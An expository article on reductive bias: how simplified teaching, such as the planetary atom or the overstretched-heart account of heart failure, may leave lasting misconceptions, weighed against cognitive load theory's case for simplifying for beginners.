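# Reductive bias and the lasting errors left by simplified expert training

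## How a useful simplification can become a lasting error

Reductive bias is the tendency, in learning and teaching, to treat complex material as simpler than it is. The researchers who coined the term studied medical students in the 1980s and reported that simplifications that help beginners, including good analogies, can become errors that persist even after correct teaching. Other education researchers doubt this or think beginners need the simplifications. The disagreement matters to anyone explaining something complicated to people who will act on the explanation.

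Children, for example, often first learn to picture the atom as a tiny solar system, with electrons circling a nucleus as planets circle the sun. This picture is useful because it correctly puts a small, positively charged core in the middle and negative charges outside. Niels Bohr's 1913 version, in which electrons keep to orbits of fixed size, also explains why hydrogen gives off light only at particular wavelengths. But a charge that orbited like a planet would lose energy and spiral into the nucleus in about a hundred-billionth of a second, and Bohr could not explain why the electron doesn't. In Erwin Schrödinger's 1926 account, the electron has no fixed distance from the nucleus, only a higher probability of being found in some places than in others.

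Some university students still draw the electron on a ring, keeping the beginner's picture past the point where it helps. McKagan, Perkins and Wieman found this in the final exams of a physics course for engineers, as they report in *Why we should teach the Bohr model and how to teach it* (2007). They also note that working scientists often use this picture, Bohr's model of the atom, for simple problems. Using the model becomes an error only when someone takes it for a complete description of the atom or applies it where it fails.

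### The terms

A misconception is a systematic wrong belief about how something works that many learners share. It differs from a slip, where the student knew better, and from a gap, where the student has little or no belief. Kaltakci Gurel, Eryılmaz and McDermott (2015), in *A Review and Comparison of Diagnostic Instruments to Identify Students’ Misconceptions*, list other names for roughly the same thing, including "alternative conceptions", "naïve beliefs" and "children's ideas", and settle on "misconception" for ideas that contradict accepted scientific theory. A misconception is entrenched when it persists after the learner has met the correct account. According to *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, misconceptions in science often survive direct instruction, though researchers have studied the problem less in medical education than elsewhere.

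A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves, used to predict and explain it. Someone who pictures the electron orbiting the nucleus, for example, will expect it to stay at one distance from the nucleus. However, McKagan and colleagues point to evidence that students' thinking is often fragmentary and shifts with the context, so calling it a "model" may overstate its coherence.

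Many mental models begin as analogies, which explain one thing (the target) by comparing it to something familiar (the source). The solar system is the source for the atom, and water in pipes is a common source for electric current. Only some features of a source fit its target. Planets attract one another while electrons repel one another, so a learner who assumes that electrons attract one another will be wrong. The target can also have important features with no counterpart in the source, and these are easier to overlook. Nothing in the solar system corresponds to an electron changing its energy level and giving off light, so the analogy won't bring that to mind.

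Transfer, which means using knowledge on cases that differ from the ones in the lesson, is hardest in ill-structured domains. Spiro, Coulson and colleagues (1988) use this term in *Cognitive Flexibility Theory* for fields in which each case involves many interacting concepts, combined differently from case to case. Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1991) give the example of high blood pressure in *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding*. Two patients with the same diagnosis may need quite different explanations, one based on the stretchiness of the blood vessels and the other on hormones or blood volume. Whether a domain is ill-structured depends as much on how the knowledge is used as on the subject. Mechanics is a well-structured subject, for example, but using it to build an actual bridge is an ill-structured task.

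### Three stages of learning

Rand Spiro, an educational psychologist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues divide learning into three stages. In the introductory stage, students get a general sense of the field, and tests measure recognition and recall. In the advanced stage, students must, in the group's phrase, "get it right", which means understanding the concepts accurately, reasoning with them, and applying them to new cases. The last stage, practised expertise, takes many years of experience. The group observed that psychologists had often compared novices with experts but had paid little attention to the stage in between. Medical school belongs to that middle stage, since students arrive knowing some biology and are expected to treat patients when they leave.

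Because the aims differ, habits that suit one stage can be wrong for the next. An introductory course sensibly teaches newcomers one topic at a time, using clean examples and leaving out exceptions. The advanced learner then finds that the topics depend on each other and that exceptions are common. Tests can hide the mismatch. *Knowledge Acquisition for Application*, the final report by Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1992) on their work for the US Army, describes students who had just finished a block of teaching on the heart and circulation. Their scores on memory tests showed no positive correlation with either deep understanding of the concepts or the ability to use them on clinical tasks. This is limited evidence, from one study of one block of teaching, but it suggests that a student can pass a memory test while holding a wrong idea that none of the questions covered.

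Simplification is still unavoidable. *Is there more than the sewage plant?*, a study of what new university students believe about the urban water cycle, describes a trade-off. Too much detail overloads learners, while too little leaves gaps, which people fill with guesses that satisfy them but may be wrong.

### How researchers find misconceptions

Recall scores can miss misconceptions, so Spiro's group looked for them with open-ended probes. The group polled medical teachers and practitioners for concepts that were both important in practice and hard for students, then asked students broad but focused questions about them, such as how the heart muscle produces its force. The long answers showed students' reasoning as well as their conclusions, which let the group see how small errors reinforced one another. The group thinks a quick survey of many topics would have missed this. The method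 is slow, though, and interviewers need training and may unintentionally steer the answers.

Asking for explanations can also mislead researchers. In *A new approach for uncovering student resources with multiple-choice questions* (2019), physics students had to explain every answer option, including those they thought wrong. On a question about shells fired at two ships, 14 students wrote that the first target would be hit sooner because it was closer. None of the 14 thought that answer the most likely, and on average they gave it an 18% chance. A researcher who only counted explanations would have wrongly recorded 14 cases of a misconception.

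Think-aloud interviews reduce this risk. The student says every thought aloud while working through a problem, and the interviewer speaks only to remind the student to keep talking. The interviewer saves follow-up questions for the end, because people who have to justify themselves along the way tend to reason more tidily than they otherwise would. Reinhart, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Think-aloud interviews*, held 42 of these sessions with 32 statistics students at Carnegie Mellon University and found that some wrong answers came from the questions themselves. One item described drawing a numbered ticket from a box, losing it, and drawing again. It was meant to test whether students saw that the second draw depended on the first, but four of eleven students weren't sure whether the lost ticket had gone back into the box. The team rewrote the item so that a duck eats the ticket, and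 both students who tried the new version understood it. Such interviews cannot show how common an error is, so the team also set the questions as homework for whole classes.

Multiple-choice concept tests are designed to detect misconceptions. Designers take the wrong options from things students have said in interviews, so each wrong choice points to a particular misconception. A teacher can give the test to hundreds of people and score it at once, but a student may pick the right option for a wrong reason or by luck. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues describe how test designers have responded by adding a second question that asks for the reason behind the answer and a third that asks how sure the student is. A wrong answer with a wrong reason and high confidence counts as a misconception. The same answers with low confidence count as a gap in knowledge, which needs a different remedy.

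The wording of a question can also obscure what people understand. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025), a test on how wings work, quotes an earlier warning that students can use an expert's terms but understand them differently. Its developers checked the questions in interviews with physics students and brought 3D-printed wings to interviews with laypeople. A neighbouring question can affect answers too. McKagan and colleagues asked one class to describe a hydrogen atom and then to answer a follow-up that required Schrödinger's account, and 72% used that account in their description. In the next class, which had no follow-up, 60% did. The researchers concluded that the follow-up had been prompting the better answer.

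Prediction tasks are another way to test understanding. The researcher describes a set-up, asks the student what will happen, shows the result, and asks the student to explain any difference. This is a good way to find students who can recite the right definition but still expect the wrong outcome. However, a correct prediction doesn't prove that the student's model is right, since a wrong model can give right answers over part of its range. Bohr's model of the atom, for example, is wrong but gives the correct wavelengths for hydrogen.

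Of the 273 studies that Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues reviewed, 58% used more than one method, which is unsurprising given these blind spots.

### Finding an error is not finding its cause

Even when a careful study finds an entrenched misconception in students who began with a simplified account, the students may have had the idea before they came to class. *Intuitive concepts in internal medicine and their occurrence in undergraduate medical students* traces most misconceptions to simple everyday notions. A review of physics teaching, *Insights into teaching quantum mechanics in secondary and lower undergraduate education* (2017), says that students hold on to the planetary atom because it matches their classical view of the world, in which things have definite positions and paths. If so, students might invent something like it even if their teacher left it out.

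Spiro's group lists three origins for the misleading analogies they met. Teachers offered some as a first step, with warnings about their limits. Others came from teachers and textbook authors who had the misconception themselves, and students made up some unaided. Feltovich and colleagues accordingly claim only that the misconceptions seem "at least partially traceable" to introductory ways of thinking and teaching. A stronger claim would require comparing two groups of similar learners, one that starts with the simplification and one that doesn't, after giving both the same correct account and the same test. Such comparisons are hard to arrange. McKagan's group wanted one for the atom but could not persuade any lecturer at the University of Colorado to leave out the Bohr model.

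### Where the idea came from, and a newer use for it

Spiro worked on reductive bias with Paul Feltovich and Richard Coulson of the Southern Illinois University School of Medicine. The earliest use of the term they cite is in a 1986 paper on how students misunderstand heart failure. By 1988 they had listed forms the bias takes, such as treating a changing process as static or interacting parts as independent. Their proposed remedy, cognitive flexibility theory, holds that advanced learners need several representations of each concept and many varied cases, and they built computer programs to supply both. The Army Research Institute and the Office of Naval Research funded much of the work, hoping to help people such as battlefield commanders who must act in situations that no rule quite fits. In 1992, Spiro and colleagues told the Army that the experimental support for their remedy was still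 tentative.

Overseers, the people who judge, approve or stop what an AI system proposes to do, now face a similar difficulty. A system might plan how to reroute electricity across a region during a storm, in thousands of linked steps. The overseer cannot follow all of them, so somebody, or the system itself, teaches her a simplified account in which the grid is like a road network and the plan sends traffic around a closed bridge. This account lets her ask sensible questions instead of approving or refusing the plan blindly. But electricity spreads over every path open to it, while a driver picks one route, and the plan might fail because of that difference. A medical student with a wrong idea about the heart can at least go back to the textbook, but the overseer may have no fuller account that she could read and no exam to show her that she has misunderstood.

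How worried she should be depends on questions that researchers have not settled. The most basic is whether the first model causes the later error or only shapes a mistake the learner would have made anyway. Researchers also disagree about whether a misconception is a coherent theory, which a good enough argument might defeat, or a loose set of fragments. If it is a set of fragments, the same person may reason well about one plan and badly about the next, and no single argument will correct every fragment. It is also unclear whether later teaching can undo an early model or only adds a correct answer while the old model remains.

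## The view that early simplifications block later learning: the evidence from medical students

Rand Spiro, Paul Feltovich and Richard Coulson argued in detail that a learner's first model can cause later errors in two ways. First, a student who has a simple and satisfying account of a subject tends to keep it and make small adjustments when a fresh start is necessary. Second, out of habit, the student keeps studying the way introductory courses taught, even when the material requires a different approach.

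If this is right, becoming an expert includes a stage of undoing earlier learning. Spiro and colleagues add that a simple account can give students a false sense of understanding, so they stop looking for a better one. They also warn that teachers cannot build up some subjects from parts. When each part of a system changes how the others behave, a student who learns the parts separately learns something false about each, and putting the parts together later will not correct it.

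The group accepted that teachers can and should teach well-structured subjects simply, and that complexity can confuse people who aren't ready for it. But they wanted teachers to introduce complications as soon as students could cope with them, and were willing to let students feel less confident at first if they ended up understanding more.

### The main forms of the bias

The group interviewed medical students at length, often about the heart and circulation, and catalogued the reductive biases it found. The table lists eight, with examples from Spiro and colleagues and Feltovich and colleagues.

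| Form of the bias | Medical example |
|---|---|
| Treating something that changes as static | Students confuse blood flow, which is a rate, with an amount of blood. They then expect a rise in the heart's output to raise the pressure in the veins, when it lowers it. |
| Treating interacting parts as independent | Students assume that a muscle fibre behaves in the beating heart as it does alone in a laboratory. |
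| Assuming one cause across the whole range | Students give a single reason why a muscle fibre's strength varies with its length, although the cause at short lengths differs from the cause at long ones. |
| Taking an analogy as an identity | Students who compare the circulation to household plumbing overlook the effects of stretchy vessels and a pulsing pump. |
| Breaking a continuous process into steps | Students picture blood moving round the body in stages, and misjudge how flow out of the heart affects flow back into it. |
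| Treating similar things as the same | Students treat the density of blood as if it were its viscosity, or thickness. |
| Giving a technical term its everyday meaning | "Compliance" means the stretchiness of a vessel, but some students think it means that the vessel obeys orders from the nervous system. |
| Limiting a general principle to special cases | Some students think that only small blood vessels resist the flow of blood. |

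Teachers share these biases. Spiro and colleagues describe an unintended "conspiracy of convenience", in which the simple version of a subject is easier for students to learn, lecturers to teach, authors to write up and examiners to mark. That may be why the group found memory tests such a poor guide to understanding, since a good mark on a test that rewards the simple version gives students no reason to doubt it.

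Some people may be more inclined to simplify than others. Spiro and colleagues asked 60 medical students many questions about how the world works and what learning involves, each with one answer that favoured simplicity and one that favoured complexity. A factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, identified 15 questions on quite different subjects. Students who chose the simple answer to one tended to choose it for the others, which suggests simplifying is partly a general outlook. However, the questions measured opinions, and the result doesn't show that students with the simpler outlook make more mistakes about the heart, or that their schooling gave them that outlook.

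### What makes a concept hard

The group also tried to work out which concepts people are likely to get wrong. Feltovich and colleagues list eight dimensions along which a concept can be simple or complex. A concept is harder if its quantities keep changing, if its processes interact, or if its effects are out of proportion to their causes (nonlinear). It is also harder if several things happen at once, if change is continuous instead of stepwise, if the rules hold only under certain conditions, if nobody can picture the process, or if the result comes from the whole system and not from any one part.

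The gap between the right idea and the wrong one matters most. In the group's view, students readily adopt and keep a wrong idea when it lies at the simple end of these dimensions and the correct idea lies at the complex end. They are even more likely to keep it if it fits their everyday sense of how things work, if familiar examples seem to confirm it, or if teachers and textbooks repeat it. The group meant this to help teachers, who cannot spend hours on every concept, decide which ones deserve the time.

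### The misconception about heart failure

The group's main example concerns congestive heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. Understanding the mistake requires knowing how muscle works. A muscle fibre contains a long row of tiny units called sarcomeres. Thick filaments of the protein myosin lie in the middle of each sarcomere, and thin filaments of the protein actin reach in from both ends. Small arms on the myosin attach to the actin, pull it toward the middle, let go, and attach again further along. The filaments slide past each other without changing length, and the sarcomere gets shorter.

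How hard the fibre pulls depends on overlap and activation. Overlap matters because an arm can pull only if there is actin within its reach. Activation is the chemical process that makes places on the actin available for the arms to grip. When activation is weak, few arms pull, even if the overlap is perfect.

Physiologists measured how strength depends on length by fixing muscle fibres from the hind legs of frogs at various lengths, activating them fully and recording the pull. A plot of the results, the length-tension curve, looks like a hill with a flat top. The fibre pulls most strongly at middle lengths and weakly when it is very short or very long. Overlap explains the weak pull of a very long fibre, in which many of the arms have no actin to grip.

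Another curve, the Frank-Starling relationship, describes the whole heart. When more blood fills a ventricle, one of the heart's two main pumping chambers, the ventricle contracts more forcefully. The curve rises and then levels off, so it resembles the near side and top of the hill.

The heart consists of muscle fibres, and a skeletal muscle fibre that is too long pulls weakly. Doctors can also see that a failing heart is enlarged. A student who puts these facts together may wrongly conclude that the heart fails because it has filled with so much blood that its fibres have stretched past the length at which they pull hardest. One second-year student pictured the myosin arms as little people hauling on a rope and gradually losing their grip as the fibre stretched.

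According to Spiro and colleagues, this reverses cause and effect. A failing heart contracts weakly because its chemistry no longer activates the muscle properly, and it enlarges as a result. The group relied on research from the 1960s to the 1980s. They noted that some details of how activation fails were still unknown, but they were confident that overstretching could not be the cause.

The two explanations differ as the list of dimensions would suggest. Overlap is easy to picture, and force seems to increase in proportion to it. Activation involves calcium, several proteins and the pumps that move ions through the cell, all working at once, and its effects vary with the length of the fibre.

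### Four errors that support one another

The group found four smaller errors within this large one. All are understandable, and all come partly from how scientists run experiments or how teachers explain the results.

Students assume that overlap explains the whole length-tension curve. The group says that it explains only the peak and the decline at long lengths. At short lengths the fibre is weak because shortening automatically reduces activation, and when experimenters override this, the force rises almost to its maximum. Students prefer a single explanation for a smooth curve, and a popular comparison with a rowing crew supplies it, since oars might tangle in a boat that is too short. The frog experiments also hid the role of activation by keeping it at its maximum throughout. Frog muscle became the standard example partly because it is large and easy to mount, and because British law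 on animal experiments did not count amphibians as animals.

Students also assume that heart muscle behaves like skeletal muscle, the kind that moves a frog's leg. In the group's account, the curve of pull against length keeps rising for heart muscle at lengths where skeletal muscle weakens, and a heart fibre suffers permanent damage before it can be stretched much further. Heart muscle also twitches at less than full activation, unlike skeletal muscle, so its strength can vary greatly at any given length. Laboratory work made the two kinds look more alike than they are. Researchers measured the heart muscle curve in the papillary muscles, which control the heart's valves and are conveniently straight, instead of in the muscle that pumps the blood. They also used drugs to raise the muscle's activation. Textbooks commonly introduced heart muscle with the skeletal curve.

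The resemblance between the curves also encourages people to assume that the Frank-Starling curve is simply the fibre's curve on a larger scale, which the group disputes partly on geometrical grounds. A hollow organ can hold much more blood with only a small increase in the length of its fibres. If a ventricle were a thin-walled sphere, doubling the blood in it would lengthen the fibres around it by only about a quarter. The heart therefore works mostly at fibre lengths near the peak of the fibre's curve, and the group attributes the extra force of a fuller heart to activation. The small downturn that some textbooks print at the end of the Frank-Starling curve looks like the start of the fibre curve's descent, but it comes from experiments in which researchers forced in so much blood that they destroyed the muscle.

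The students' last step is to conclude that the heart fails because its fibres stretch too far. The group says two features of the intact heart prevent this. A mesh of collagen limits how far the fibres can stretch, and if they still become too long, the heart adds sarcomeres in line with the old ones, which returns each sarcomere to a more normal length. An isolated fibre has neither protection, so students who reason from the fibre to the heart miss both. Medical training also makes the enlarged heart memorable as a classic sign of failure, and students can easily mistake that sign for the cause.

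The group thought these errors formed a network in which each belief gives the student a reason to accept the others, so correcting one might not undo the rest. A student who thinks that heart muscle weakens at long lengths will expect the Frank-Starling curve to turn down, and seeing that downturn in a textbook also leads students to expect the weakening. Students who believe that overlap explains everything about a single fibre have already left out activation, so they don't think of it later as a rival explanation. Students can also reason backwards from a swollen, failing heart and find an apparent cause in the far side of the length-tension curve.

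Spiro and colleagues describe a similar pattern in beliefs about blood vessels. Students who think a stretchy vessel merely gives way to the blood more easily come to see veins as storage tanks, and then blood pressure as the weight of liquid in a bucket. Together these beliefs lead them to think that the heart alone does the work of moving blood.

Such a network would explain why the heart-failure misconception is so hard to correct. If a lecturer convinces a student that heart muscle has no far side to its curve, the student still has the enlarged heart, the downturn in the textbook and the rowing crew as reasons to blame stretching. But the network is a hypothesis that the group drew from patterns in what students told them. To test it directly, researchers could correct one of the beliefs and then check whether the others weakened or the student went back to the old one.

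### How common the error was

The group interviewed 28 medical students, 14 from each of the first two years, shortly after their year's teaching on the heart and circulation. An interview on a single concept took about two hours. The researchers began with broad questions, asking what analogies the student used and then for a general explanation. They next asked narrower questions about definitions, then broader ones about clinical problems. This order let them hear the student's own account before their questions could suggest a different one.

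Eighteen of the 28 students (64%) explained heart failure by overstretching, alone or with other causes. The researchers counted only clear statements, so the true share may be higher. The students' main textbook gave the activation account, and its chapter on heart failure did not mention overstretching. Many students could also describe activation accurately when the interviewers asked about it directly, but they did not use this correct mechanism to explain why hearts fail.

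The error was more common among second-year students (11 of 14) than first-year students (7 of 14). This fits the idea that further teaching fails to remove the error, but the two groups were different students, and a difference this large could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

The group also heard the overstretching explanation from some established cardiologists and found it in textbooks, including a respected 1982 cardiology text. They don't report how many doctors or textbooks gave it, so we can't tell from their work how common the error was among practising doctors.

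### Whether other researchers found the same thing

In *Causal Reasoning about Complex Physiological Mechanisms by Novices*, Chawla and Patel describe similar mistakes on an exam question about a man with a blood clot that blocks the artery to his right lung and half of the vessels in his left. All the blood pumped by the right side of the heart has to pass through the lungs, so it must now flow through the quarter of them that is still open. That quarter receives 3.5 litres a minute instead of the usual 1.5 or so. Yet 19 of the 40 second-year students in the sample wrote that the open part of the left lung would receive less blood than usual. Some apparently reasoned that if half the lung is blocked, it must get half the flow. Others considered the left lung by itself and forgot that it would also receive the blood diverted from the right. Chawla and Patel attribute these errors partly to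 the static, oversimplified pictures that Spiro's group had described.

At Leiden University, Versteeg and Paul Steendijk sorted the written answers of 156 first-year medical students to questions about blood pressure, flow and resistance (Versteeg, 2021, *At the heart of learning*). One student wrote that a vessel did not have the capacity for twice the flow, as though flow were an amount of blood that had to fit inside. Others thought that narrowing a vessel would change the pressure only at the narrow point. These answers are weak evidence that early simplifications block later learning. The researchers do not say how many students made each mistake, and they used the theory of reductive bias to group the answers, which made them more likely to find it. The students were also at the first seminar of their course, and a little more teaching might have corrected many of them.

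Both studies tested students at a single time. Finding out whether such errors last requires comparing people at different levels of training or following the same people for years. In *Progressions of Conceptual Models of Cardiovascular Physiology and their Relationship to Expertise*, Kaufman, Patel and Magder (1992) asked 15 people at different levels, from a biology graduate to an academic cardiologist, to predict how a change in one part of the circulation would affect the rest. Understanding generally improved with experience. The biology graduate got 38% of the predictions right, not much better than the roughly 30% expected from guessing, and the academic cardiologist got 89%. But a practising cardiologist got only 76%, and one of the two residents (qualified doctors training in cardiology) got 58%.

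One of the mistakes was most common among the more advanced participants. Six of the 15, including both residents, confused the resistance of the veins, which slows blood on its way back to the heart, with their compliance, which lets them store it. They thought that raising the resistance of a large vein would reduce its storage space and send more blood to the heart, when it would mainly obstruct the flow. Kaufman and colleagues connect this mistake with the common teaching that veins store blood, which they say is true of the smallest veins but not of the large ones that lead to the heart. The mistake therefore looks more like something people picked up during training than a naive belief that training failed to remove. With only 15 participants this is a modest result, but it supports the claim that a convenient simplification can create a new error.

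Some errors in the study had less support from other beliefs. A fourth-year student had a largely coherent model of the circulation but believed that the pressure the heart pumps against has no effect on how much blood it ejects. That one false belief led him to answer many questions wrong, and he scored 51%. An error like this should be easier to correct than a network of errors, since a teacher would need to change only one belief.

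A Finnish study that followed the same students over time had more hopeful results. Södervik, Mikkilä-Erdmann and Chi, in *Conceptual change challenges in medicine during professional development*, tested 119 medical students before and after a six-week course on the heart and circulation, and again in their second year. At the start, 37 students (31%) misunderstood the system as a whole. Some, for example, thought blood travels in one loop, rather than one through the lungs and another through the rest of the body. The course made little difference, and 33 students had such an error when it ended. By the second year, only three did. Of the 37 who started with one, 26 now had the correct model, and most of the others made only smaller factual mistakes, such as mixing up the names of vessels.

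The tests changed between the two years, so part of this improvement may come from easier questions. Even so, the result counts against the idea that an early wrong model usually blocks later learning. It is also compatible with what Spiro's group found about heart failure. Some early errors may fade as students learn more, while others may last because the correct idea is harder and authorities support the wrong one. The two loops are easy to draw, and no textbook teaches that there is only one, whereas activation is hard to picture, and students could find the wrong account of heart failure in print.

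### Whether simplified teaching caused the errors

The most serious weakness in the case is that the researchers did not randomly assign students to a simplified or a full early course. Instead, Spiro's group inferred the causes of the heart-failure error by comparing what students told them with what textbooks, lecturers and laboratories had taught.

The inference is somewhat persuasive. People don't grow up with beliefs about sarcomeres, so students must have built this error at least partly from things they learned. The skeletal curve that students wrongly apply to the heart is also the one textbooks use to introduce it.

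The misconception has other possible explanations. Most people know that elastic goes slack if they stretch it too often, and students might apply that to the heart however they first learned about muscle. Some textbooks stated the misconception as fact, so students who believed them learned a false explanation rather than misusing a true but simplified one. Students who prefer simple explanations might make the same error even after a course that left nothing out. The interviews are therefore good evidence that students build lasting errors out of simplified material, but much weaker evidence that fuller teaching at the start would have prevented those errors. Testing that would require experiments on the order of teaching.

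### Whether the errors affect medical practice

Even a lasting error about muscle fibres might do little harm. Much of a doctor's working knowledge is of diseases and their signs, and a doctor can often diagnose a patient without thinking about physiology. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which using basic science often failed to improve the diagnoses of either students or experts. Kaufman (1992) goes further in the doctoral thesis *Conceptual Understanding of Complex Biomedical Concepts*, concluding from such research that people do not use basic science to solve routine medical problems and that it can hinder them as well as help. On this view, a cardiologist could be wrong about why hearts fail and still treat heart failure correctly.

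Other researchers think doctors gradually absorb basic science into their clinical knowledge, so that it shapes their judgement even when they don't consciously reason from it. Södervik and colleagues consider this the better-supported view. If it is right, a doctor's misunderstanding of physiology could affect a diagnosis without the doctor noticing.

The danger is easier to see when someone does have to reason from physiology. Feltovich and colleagues describe a student considering a patient with severe vomiting and diarrhoea. Vomiting removes acid from the body, and diarrhoea removes bicarbonate, which neutralises acid. The student concluded that it was better to have both at once, because the two losses would cancel out. This treats acidity as separate from the rest of the body's chemistry and ignores that the patient is losing fluid both ways. One of the residents in the study by Kaufman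 and colleagues predicted that compressing the veins leading to the heart would greatly increase the heart's output. He was thinking of a common clinical situation in which the diaphragm presses on the abdomen. According to the researchers, this compression would severely reduce the blood returning to the heart. These were answers to test questions, but a doctor who acted on such reasoning could hurt someone.

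Södervik and colleagues looked for a more systematic link. In the second year, students who understood the circulation better also gave better explanations of why varicose veins make legs swell. The correlation was 0.32, so one score accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. In the third year, 31 of the students tried to diagnose a written case of a blood clot in the lung. Of the 16 who had shown a misconception in earlier years, 11 (69%) gave a wrong diagnosis or none, compared with 6 of the 15 who had not (40%). With so few students, this difference was not statistically significant. The students who struggled most had not taken part in this final stage, so the study may have missed a larger effect. But even a clear difference would not prove that misconceptions caused the wrong diagnoses, since students who find physiology difficult may find diagnosis difficult for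 the same reasons.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest why such errors can survive into a medical career. Engineers apply basic principles constantly and have many chances to discover that they have misunderstood one. Doctors have fewer, because their work rarely tests a belief about the circulation directly, and a patient may recover or get worse for many other reasons. An error that goes unnoticed in practice may be harmless, or it may do damage that nobody traces back to it. To find out which, researchers would have to study how doctors' mistaken beliefs affect their treatment of real patients, which none of these studies did.

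## The view that learners need a simple model first

Other researchers argue that beginners can think about only a few new things at a time, so a full and accurate account may teach them less than a simple one that is partly wrong. If these researchers are right, leaving out the simple account would not protect students from error, because they would have nothing to build on or would build on whatever explanation they made up.

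### The limits of working memory

The most developed form of this argument is cognitive load theory. John Sweller, an educational psychologist at the University of New South Wales, and his colleagues base it on the difference between working memory and long-term memory. Working memory holds what a person is consciously thinking about. It can handle perhaps two or three new pieces of information at once when the person has to relate them to each other. According to *Cognitive Load Theory and Complex Learning*, it loses almost all new information after about 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing it.

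These limits apply only to new information. Long-term memory stores what people have learned as schemas, which are patterns that tie many details together. A person can bring a whole schema to mind as a single item. A child learning to read has to deal with each letter in "elephant", while an adult sees one word. Sweller's group thinks experts owe their skill to their stored schemas, since they are no better than anyone else at handling details that are new to them.

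How hard a topic is to understand therefore depends on how many of its parts the learner must hold in mind together, which the theory calls element interactivity. Sweller, Pollock and Chandler (2002), in *Assimilating complex information*, contrast a language's vocabulary with its grammar. A student can learn the word for "dog" without knowing the word for "table", so learning a long list of words takes time but doesn't overload working memory. But to put the words of a sentence in the right order, the student has to think about several of them at once.

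### Counting the parts of one idea

Even a simple electric circuit can have too many parts for a beginner. Barbara White and John Frederiksen built computer tutors at BBN Laboratories, a research company in Massachusetts. One of their programs used a rule for working out whether a battery will light a bulb, which they give in White and Frederiksen (1986), *Intelligent Tutoring Systems Based upon Qualitative Model Evolutions*. Slightly simplified, the rule requires a learner to check four things:

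- whether an unbroken path leads from one end of the bulb to the positive side of the battery;
- whether an unbroken path leads from the other end to the negative side;
- whether anything connects those two paths, so that current can bypass the bulb;
- whether that connection has any resistance, because a connection with none puts the bulb out.

The answer depends on all four together, which is already more than two or three. The load on a beginner is even heavier, because each condition contains ideas he may not have. White and Frederiksen interviewed seven high school students who had met some physics in middle school. Only one understood that electricity needs a complete circuit. The others expected a bulb to light when just one of the necessary switches was closed, and to shine twice as brightly with two closed on the same side. All seven thought a bulb would stay lit after someone closed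 a switch that gave the current a resistance-free path around it. Five said they didn't know what "not resistive" meant. An electrician would see the same circuit as one item, a shorted bulb.

Cognitive load theory predicts that one of these students will store no schema if a teacher explains the whole rule at once. While he works out the path to the negative side of the battery, he will lose track of the other path or forget what resistance is. He will never have all the conditions in mind together, so he won't see how they combine. He may remember a phrase or two, but the next lesson will be as hard for him as this one.

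The theory is hard to disprove. Researchers can count the parts of a task, but they have to use tests or a teacher's judgement to estimate what each learner already knows. If students cope with material that should have overloaded them, a defender can always suggest that they knew more than anyone thought.

### Teaching the parts before the connections

Sweller and colleagues tested the theory in four experiments on the order of teaching. Everyone studied the material in two rounds. One group first studied the separate parts, without the connections between them, and then the full account. The other group studied the full account both times. The researchers expected the first group to understand more in the end, even if it understood less at first.

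In the two experiments with novices, the students who began with the separate parts did better, although they had studied the full account only once. In the two with people who already knew something about the subject, the order made no difference. The researchers then tested people from those last two experiments on material they knew less well, and they also did better when they began with the parts. The effect of the order therefore depended on how much people knew about the particular subject, not on whether they were good learners in general.

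*Interactions between the isolated-interactive elements effect and levels of learner expertise* presents further evidence from an accountancy class that the effect depends on expertise. Researchers connect this with a broader pattern called the expertise reversal effect, in which a method that helps beginners stops helping, or even gets in the way, once they know more. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, because Spiro's medical students were past the introductory stage, and cognitive load theory also predicts that a simplified account becomes less useful by then.

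However, these experiments support only simplifying by leaving things out. The novices learned parts of the correct account and then learned how the parts connect. They did not learn a false model that they would later have to reject, such as an atom that works like a solar system, so the results may not apply to lessons that do teach one.

### How soon to add the complications

Spiro's group also accepted starting simply with well-structured material, provided that complications followed as soon as learners were ready. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) add in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* that simplicity particularly suits people who won't study the subject further, and that better teaching methods could make other learners ready sooner.

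Cognitive load theory implies that learners are ready to study how parts connect once they know each part well enough to think of it as a single item. Spiro's group could accept this for many subjects but still reject it for those whose parts behave differently when combined. Someone who has learned what a battery, a switch and a bulb do can still use all of that knowledge when wiring them together. But if a muscle fibre behaves differently in a beating heart than in a laboratory, as Spiro's group argued, a student who has learned about the isolated fibre must unlearn some of that knowledge as well as add to it.

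### Building one model on another

White and Frederiksen's answer was to plan the whole sequence of simple models in advance, so that each would prepare the student for the next. Students first learn to work out whether a bulb is on or off, then whether it will get brighter or dimmer when something in the circuit changes, and only after that how to calculate its brightness. Each stage has smaller steps. The computer moves students on by setting problems they can solve with the next model but not with their present one, which gives them a reason to change it.

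The researchers chose even the earliest explanations with the later ones in mind. They explained circuits through voltage, the electrical difference between two points that drives a current, because the later stages would depend on it. They didn't also tell beginners that current looks for the easiest path, because they thought that giving both explanations would only confuse them about what causes what. Cognitive flexibility theory recommends several representations of each concept, so it conflicts with this approach, at least for beginners.

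The seven high school students each spent about five hours on the on-or-off stage. By the end, all of them could correctly predict whether bulbs would light and could find faults in single-loop circuits. This was impressive progress, but there was no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the graded sequence worked better than an ordinary course of the same length. Some of the students' ideas still differed from the models in the program. White and Frederiksen blamed their own design for these misconceptions and did not think they were inevitable.

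The program used in the trial taught students rules for where voltages would appear, but gave no physical reason for them. White and Frederiksen (1988), in *Explorations in Understanding How Physical Systems Work*, report that the students made up their own reasons, which were wrong and usually contradicted the rules they had just learned. If that is typical, students whose teacher withholds a simple model because it isn't quite true may invent a worse one.

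White and Frederiksen therefore designed a simple physical model to fill the gap. It treats a resistor as a row of slices, each with its own electric charge. At every tick of a clock, charge moves between neighbouring slices according to one rule:

flow = 0.2 × difference in charge

If one slice has a charge of 0 and its neighbour has −5, the difference is 5 and one unit moves, leaving −1 and −4. The difference is then 3, so 0.6 of a unit moves, leaving −1.6 and −3.4. The flow keeps shrinking until it stops with both slices at −2.5. In a complete circuit, the battery keeps its two ends at different charges, so the flow settles at a steady rate, with as much charge entering each slice as leaving it. Students who watch this can work out the standard laws of circuits for themselves. The model is far from complete, since it ignores the forces between charges that are further apart, but students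 don't have to unlearn any of it when they reach those laws.

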